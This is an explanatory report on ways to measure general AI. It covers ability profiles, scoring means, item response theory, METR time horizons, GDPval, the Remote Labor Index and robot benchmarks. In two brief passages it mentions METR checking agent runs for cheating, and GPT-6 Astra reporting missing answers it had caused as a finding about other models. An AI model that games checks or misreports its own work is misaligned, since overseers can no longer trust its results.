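A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw score, because 70% correct could be an excellent result on one test and a poor one on another. But a percentile also depends on how widely people's scores are spread. Suppose almost everyone scores between 90% and 94% on an attention task, while scores on a planning task range from 20% to 90%. A system that improves by five points on each could rise from near the bottom to near the top in attention but hardly move in planning. Percentiles also stop at 100, so they can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

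Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on each of them.

Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is much harder than being an average person. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only 1 person in 1,024 (one half multiplied by itself ten times) would do it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher. If scores were bell-shaped and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 1 in 11.

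The profile also needs error bars because badly chosen tasks can distort a result, a task may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to test, and a language model can give quite different answers to the same question asked twice. Google has since started work on reliability more generally. In November, Kelly (2026) announced a separate reliability benchmark of 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*.

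DeepMind wants to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, which makes it harder to isolate a single mental ability. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory.

### What the hackathon produced

DeepMind published the framework without the tasks needed to apply it. To collect some, it ran a public contest from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues asked for tests of the five faculties with the biggest gaps in existing benchmarks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000.

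Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize for executive functions. Its designer explains the thinking behind it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to drop the old plan. In one run, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku wrote that its farm could no longer be ready in time and that building it had been a critical mistake. It then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

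In the battle games, the player commands three creatures and has to discover which of them beat which opponents. The small model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures until about turn 13. The rules then reversed, and it did not explore again. All five people who tried the games found them quite trivial.

The designer had first considered a test of metacognition that used bets. A model's stated confidence may not affect what it does, whereas a bet shows how it acts on its confidence. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4, and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who wants to maximize expected winnings should answer only when more than 80% sure. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right is acting far more confidently than it should, whatever confidence it reports.

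*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, in which models plan employees' shifts. Ordinary optimization software can calculate the best possible schedule, so the benchmark can grade each answer from 0 to 100 instead of marking it right or wrong. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots. The average score was 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The leading model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. The scores show at what size each model's performance breaks down, but the cause is less clear. A model that plans well might still lose track of a schedule with thousands of entries, so the test may partly measure memory or attention.

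nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated.

Turn Bench and the scheduling test could serve as tasks in the first stage of DeepMind's procedure. The second stage requires knowing how the general population would do, and five testers are far too few to show that. Turn Bench's designer also doubts that success in the games predicts success at real work. Psychologists have spent decades checking whether their tests predict how people do in jobs, but there is little comparable evidence for language models.

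### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

A profile of ten scores is informative but hard to rank, so people want a single score. As percentages of the maximum for each ability, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 570 ÷ 10 = 57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

SPEC uses a geometric mean so that its choice of reference machine doesn't affect the ranking. When mental ability scores are combined, the choice of mean reflects an assumption about how the abilities work together. Ten extra points in any ability raise an arithmetic mean by the same amount, so excellent mathematics can fully make up for poor memory. With a geometric mean, doubling any score has the same effect, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80, and a zero in any ability makes the overall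 score zero.

On a test of two abilities, for example, a specialist might score 90 and 10, and a generalist 50 and 50. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50, but the specialist's geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30.

The right assumption depends on the work. Adding up a system's scores is reasonable if it can choose assignments that suit its strengths. But if every assignment has a step that requires memory, a system with no memory finishes none of them, however good it is at mathematics. Most jobs probably fall in between, partly because of the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues criticize. They chose the arithmetic mean but warn that it could mislead, because a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

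The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 1%, the arithmetic mean of its scores would rise from 57 to 57.1, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39. Hardly anyone would notice such a small improvement in memory in practice, and a tester could easily miss it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one mean by using a whole family of them:

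Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1 the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The specialist in the example above gets 50, 30 and 18 on these three means, while the generalist gets 50 on all of them. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

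Fourati's coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. A perfectly even profile keeps its original score, and an uneven one loses points. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (Fourati's figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the published table.)

This measure penalizes gaps without letting one gap cancel out every other score, but it still depends on arbitrary choices, such as having p run from −1 to 1. Fourati also has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16% instead of 0. A larger number would have given a noticeably higher result.

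Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the mean score across ten abilities and the share of puzzles solved are different quantities that could easily be similar by chance. Contest entries have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system can solve grid puzzles without any long-term memory.

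### Item response theory

All these averages start from percentages, which depend on how hard the questions are. A system that gets 60% on a hard test may be better than one that gets 80% on an easy test. Psychologists handle this with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a better way to score each faculty than adding up results.

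A common version of the theory uses this formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The number a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance rises with ability.

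| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

A question's discrimination is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If it is near zero, both groups do about equally well on the question, perhaps because its wording is confusing.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. Only the differences between ability and difficulty affect the formula, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and someone has to set them. Test-takers can be compared even if they answered different questions, as long as there is enough overlap to link them.

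The research group Epoch AI uses the same curve for its Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, but treats entire benchmarks as the questions. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, each model gets a capability, and the formula gives the model's expected score on the benchmark. This allows comparisons between old and new models even though developers stopped running the old benchmarks after saturation. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

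No value of the index corresponds to human ability, so it can show that one model is ahead of another but not that either is AGI. The index also uses a single number for each model, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at vision gets an intermediate capability, and the formula predicts both results badly. The formula can't predict results on a new benchmark until some models have been tested on it, because the benchmark's difficulty is unknown.

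### Predicting success from what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which was designed for tasks that no model has tried. A language model rates what each question requires on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level, so the question's difficulty doesn't have to be inferred from who got it right. The scales, most of which run from 0 to 5, include attention, several types of reasoning and knowledge of particular fields.

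Researchers then look at how a model's success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. Its ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as in item response theory a person has a 50% chance of success when their ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. The results across scales form a profile of the model's abilities. The scales describe the demands of tasks and do not assume that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people.

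Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly by rating the question on 18 demands and giving the ratings to a program trained on the model's earlier results. Across about 16,000 questions and 15 models, this worked better than predictors that used the wording of the questions directly, and its advantage was clearest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. How good that is depends on how often each model answers correctly, since always guessing "correct" would be 80% accurate for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly.

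AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a contest at Stanford University, uses a scoring rule that handles this better. Entrants wrote code to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organizers checked the predictions against responses they had never released. The scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the system was right and 0.8² = 0.64 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Entries closed on November 30, 2026.

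A profile of a system's abilities should meet a demanding standard: it should help us predict the system's results on tasks outside the test. A profile that doesn't may still neatly summarize past scores, but it gives us little reason to expect similar performance elsewhere.

### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

The main objection to borrowing from psychology is that factor analysis found these abilities in people. A short working-memory test is informative about a person because people who can hold digits in mind can usually hold images and sounds in mind too, but a machine that can do one may not be able to do the others.

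GPT-5's detailed scores seem to depend more on whether a task uses text than on which human ability it belongs to. In working memory, it scored 2 out of 2 for text, 0 out of 2 for sound and 1 out of 4 for images. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or for telling similar speech sounds apart. In speed, all its points came from reading, writing and arithmetic. One model's results can't establish a new set of abilities, but they do show that a single working memory score of 40% describes GPT-5 rather poorly.

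Several researchers have run factor analysis on language models, treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and found a stronger general factor than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores across models, compared with 40–50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks.

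This strong factor could support a single score for general intelligence, but it could also arise because language models improve over time. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, if later models are better at everything, scores on different tests will correlate even if separate improvements in training produced each ability.

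*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that AI models are much less independent of one another than people who take an intelligence test. Developers train their models on overlapping text from the internet, build each one to improve on its predecessors, and optimize for benchmarks they already know.

Krakauer partly controlled for the effect of time by comparing models released in the same period, on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven from the next six months. It explained 64% among four models released after September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. The decline might mean that models were starting to specialize, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. However, four models are too few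 to support that conclusion, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

Researchers also disagree about what a strong factor would mean. It could be a real mechanism that causes success on many tests, or just a convenient summary, as a price index summarizes prices without causing them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Many later psychologists accept the statistical pattern but reject any single cause. Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests do. Krakauer reports that they preferred the term "artificial general achievement", since the tests mostly reflected acquired knowledge.

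Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so it also can't detect a weakness they all share, which is a serious limitation in assessing AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study did the same, those scores would not correlate with any others and could not affect the general factor. The factor could explain 90% of the variance in the other tests even if every model forgot each conversation as soon as it ended.

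The list of human abilities is easier to defend as a checklist. If AGI means matching what people can do, it makes sense to start with that list, whether or not machines' abilities fall into the same groups. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this view. They judge what a system accomplishes rather than how it works, and they expect machines to have abilities that don't fit the list.

The abilities on a checklist still need more thorough testing in a machine than in a person. Psychologists can use a few short tasks for each ability because they know how people's results on those tasks relate to their other abilities. Testers don't have that knowledge about machines, so they have to check text, sound and images separately, and then see whether good results carry over to tasks that look quite different.

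## Measuring the work a system can do

Testers can also measure whether a system can do people's jobs, rather than test separate mental abilities. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed this in 2005 as the "employment test". He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do most paid work, so the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure the field's progress. He wanted one system that people could teach to do different jobs, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for each job.

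The coffee test, which people usually credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, evaluates a robot on one chore instead of thousands of jobs. The robot has to walk into a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, so one that can only work at a fixed counter would fail. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how the coffee machine operates.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) describes a procedure called the "Turing-AGI test". The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge assigns several days of work. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-center operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

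In the test proposed by Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, the judge can choose any work and doesn't reveal it in advance. Ng sees this as an advantage over fixed tests, because AI companies end up tuning their models to published tasks, at least indirectly. The judge's freedom to choose comes from Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation, but Ng wants to reward useful work instead of deception.

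This freedom makes results hard to compare, because different judges will set different work. Ng also doesn't say how many jobs a machine must do, and success in a call center is little evidence of skill at bookkeeping. But a test that lasts for days can reveal weaknesses that a short one misses. The hypothetical office system that forgets everything over the weekend could learn the call-center job on Friday and be unable to do it on Monday.

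### How METR calculates a time horizon

Fixed tasks are easier to repeat, but the percentage a system solves depends heavily on which tasks the designers included. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports its main result in hours instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which the system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

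METR uses more than a hundred tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time the tasks, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

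METR then runs the AI system six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. But METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of inferring it from who succeeds, so the horizon is in hours rather than arbitrary units.

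Suppose a system has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.693 with each doubling of task length. Because e^0.693 is about 2, each doubling halves the odds of success.

| Time the task takes people | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

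The system's 80% time horizon is therefore 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If its chance of success fell more steeply, with a slope of 1.386, the 80% horizon would be 2 hours.

An employer may want much more than 80% reliability. With the original slope, the system reaches 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, only on tasks that take about 2.4 minutes or less (240 ÷ 99). METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could greatly distort the result.

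A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even among tasks about as long as a system's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

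METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide up the problems. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

A time horizon has no maximum value, but METR can only measure horizons up to the length of its longest tasks, and the best models can already complete nearly all of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026. The trend since 2019 had pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of that year. The essay warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since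 METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long people take to complete them.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it released those tasks in January, METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that few of them were too hard for the newest models.

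For example, suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and a system with the slope of 0.693 completes 60% of them. Its odds of success on them are 1.5 to 1, so the curve reaches 50% at 16 × 1.5 = 24 hours, which is longer than any task in the set. If the system completes 70% of the longest tasks, the estimated horizon becomes 37 hours. With ten such tasks, one more success adds 13 hours to the estimate.

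The estimates for recent models also depend more on how METR analyzes the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on those of earlier models.

More long tasks would fix these problems, but the tasks would still cover a narrow range of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system that can do a day's worth of programming might fail at other work that takes a person minutes.

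METR's tasks are also much less messy than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need less time. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

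### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other benchmarks cover many more kinds of work, and people judge the results. For one of them, GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP) and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some examples. An account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

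Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

A system can match the professionals while scoring well below 100% on this scale. If judges called 14% of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the AI would win 43% and, with ties included, score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro won more than twice as often as it lost, so the judges clearly preferred its work on these tasks.

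The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, which together took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The average project took 29 hours, but a few are much bigger than the rest, and Scale AI gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200. Each freelancer had at least 2,000 hours of paid work on the platform Upwork.

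The AI gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Human judges, instructed to think like a reasonable client, decide whether the result is at least as good as what the freelancer delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system so far | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (launch) | Best AI agent at launch | 2.5% |
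| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Early November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the Opus 5.5 figure from Scale Labs, which runs the human judging. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest result, which Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2. A score of 41.3% means about 99 of the 240 projects passed, compared with six when the benchmark launched. Small gaps on the leaderboard mean little. For example, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra, which scored 20.83%, by one project.

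Part of the rise could come from better testing conditions. The first systems had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized drafts. But these changes can't account for most of the progress. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the designers greatly extended the time limit and installed more software. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 later scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8% in very similar setups.

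Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match people's overall verdicts on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

Judging this work is hard for an AI because some flaws are visible only in the right software, which current AI systems are bad at using. In one case, a client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track relative progress.

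GDPval's later results have the same problem. Many recent comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which an AI judge compares models' outputs with one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still ranks above Fable 5.2 on it. But GDPval-AA doesn't use the professionals' work, so the ranking doesn't show how often either model matches a professional. The 74% figure from February is still more informative for that purpose.

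### How one model scored 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won or tied 71% of GDPval's comparisons. It passed only 2.5% of RLI's projects. A reader who saw only one of these results might greatly overestimate or underestimate how much paid work AI can do.

The scoring rules explain little of the gap, since both benchmarks measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a person's. The kind of work explains much more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office documents. RLI's designers chose projects that people could judge by looking or listening, so RLI includes many videos, 3D models, product designs and pieces of music. Language models were much weaker at producing these than at producing text.

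Within RLI, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed, so project length may not be another cause, even though RLI's projects take about four times as long on average. Models still failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. With so few successes to analyze, this is weak evidence that length never matters. Still, the Center for AI Safety found that METR's method fits RLI poorly, and the center doesn't report time horizons. Human time seems to be a good measure of difficulty within programming but a bad one across such different kinds of work.

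Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, while RLI's projects came from clients who paid for the work. A client who orders drawings, renders and source files may reject all of them because of one bad file, so RLI's score is lower than the quality of a typical file would suggest.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that staff at their organization, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. The best two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have been sent back for revision. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

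*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a follow-up with six models, none of which met the employee standard. These results slightly understate what AI can do at Epoch, because the researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 became good enough at it. Epoch now partly automates that task.

APEX-Agents, a third benchmark of paid work, falls between GDPval and RLI. It comes from the company Mercor and has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The AI has to find the relevant information among many irrelevant files, and an AI judge checks its answer against a list of facts. The top score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now shows 75.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, though on a revised version of the test.

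### Who chooses the jobs

The designers of a work benchmark decide what counts when they pick the jobs, much as the choice of reference machine determined how much each environment counted in the universal intelligence formula. OpenAI started from industries' shares of GDP, and RLI from work that freelancers sell online and that judges can see or hear. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that GDP is the wrong guide because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will probably come from a few fields in which the best models are especially profitable. Its benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%.

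Any of these choices can be sensible for some purpose. An investor may care most about chip design, while a labor ministry needs to know about insurance clerks. But none of the resulting scores is the share of human work that AI can do. Hinchcliffe makes this point about Fable 5.2's 41.3%, which is a share of selected freelance projects.

Even a perfect score on a wide selection of tasks would leave out much of what a job involves. In GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, the AI gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. It never has to ask a client what they want, deal with a colleague's objection or remember a decision from last month. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it. They compare this with the effect coding agents have already had on programmers.

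### Whether doing the work requires general intelligence

The main objection to work-based definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, is that a developer might meet them through very broad training, without building a system that can learn anything new. Because most paid work is repetitive, a company could collect examples of quotes, insurance reports and floor plans, train a model on all of them, and repeat the process for one occupation after another. By Chollet's measure, the resulting system could be highly skilled but have little intelligence.

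Those who prefer to measure work can reply that a system's abilities are what matter to society. If it drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, the effects on lawyers are the same whether it learned from ten contracts or ten million. An employer has no reason to pay more for a system that learns more efficiently but produces the same work. Morris and colleagues similarly judge capabilities and ignore the process behind them.

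This reply is convincing as long as the work stays the same. But jobs change when a new law passes or a customer wants something unusual, and employees learn much of what they need after they start. A system that depends on its developers to train it would have to wait for them each time, and people would have to do the new work until enough examples existed. The two sides would agree on such a system's value this year but disagree about its value next year.

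A work benchmark can test that prediction if it includes learning. Ng's call-center example starts with a period of training, and Nilsson wanted a system that people could teach. GDPval and RLI don't teach the system a job first, so a high score on either could come from learning ability or from earlier practice.

The way scores improve offers a little indirect evidence against the idea that companies are training models for one occupation after another. If they were, we might expect sudden jumps in a few kinds of work while the others stood still. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for such jumps in more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found little sign of them and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously and across a broad range of tasks. However, training on a wide mixture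 of work at once could produce the same pattern.

### Robots and physical work

Most of these tests leave out physical work, which a large part of the population does for a living. The management professor Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this definition excludes most jobs, since using a computer is usually just one part of them.

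Robots are also a good test of generality, because engineers have long controlled them with specialized programs. A language model that controls a robot well has applied some of its ability to a very different kind of task. Language models began to do this in 2026. RoboDojo tests how well an AI can control a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. According to Hinchcliffe, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in Anthropic's tests, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, says Fable 5.2 beat most of the systems built specifically for robots. It also says the model controlled physical robots on tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, and showed the robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap.

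*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines several robot benchmarks into one index. The index ranks systems by their odds of beating an older robot-control model called π0. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months, when language models took the top two places.

Odds can make progress look larger than it is. If a system's odds of winning rise ninefold, from 10:1 to 90:1, its win rate rises from 91% to 99%. The share of tasks the best system can do reliably is easier to interpret. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months.

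This result is better evidence of general ability than another high score on office work would be, since the specialized systems were designed for the job. It doesn't show how much robot data the language models were trained on, which would affect how surprising their success is. Playground also finds that the robots are still slow and that most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved. The coffee test would be harder still, because the robot would have to find its way around a stranger's kitchen.

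## Which humans the machine is compared with

An AGI benchmark usually uses people as its reference instead of a machine, and people differ a great deal. The designers have to decide whom to test, under what conditions, and whose result to call the human score.

### Who takes the test

Benchmarks compare AI with very different groups of people. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual tasks, compares AI with people on three benchmarks, each of which tested a different kind of person. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The table also includes DeepMind's proposal and METR's tests.

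| Benchmark or proposal | People | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public, about ten per game | Median action count of those who finished the level |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median score on each game |
| Baby Vision (visual puzzles) | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Share of questions answered correctly |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Representative adults with at least a high-school education | The whole range of scores |
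| METR's time horizon | Professionals with about five years' experience | Geometric mean of successful times |
| *TasteVal* | Researchers with directly relevant experience | Best attempt at each task |

A system that beats the reference in the first row has done better than a typical member of the public who finished the test, while one that beats the reference in the last row has done better than the best of at least two specialists, each of whom was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first.

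Burnell and colleagues want to sample people widely because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They still leave out people without a high-school education or its equivalent, arguing that real-world tasks rely on knowledge that people mostly develop as adults and through schooling.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to use everyone alive as the reference. They start with questions from school and cognitive tests whose success rates are known for particular groups. A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, schooling and how much people forget. The share gives the question's level:

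level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each ability, so that the levels mean the same thing across abilities. On this scale, current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The language model's estimate is the weak point. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues could check their method only by predicting a whole test group's results from those of a subgroup.

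### Whose result counts

Once they have a sample, designers can compare the system with the median person, someone near the top, or the best person. Morris and colleagues define their levels by several of these points, from matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults to outperforming everyone.

The best human result is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on how many people took the test. The chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten people, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A system that beats the best of ten people may not have beaten anyone exceptional. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the sample's maximum on every faculty, but point out that it is difficult to say how uncertain a maximum is.

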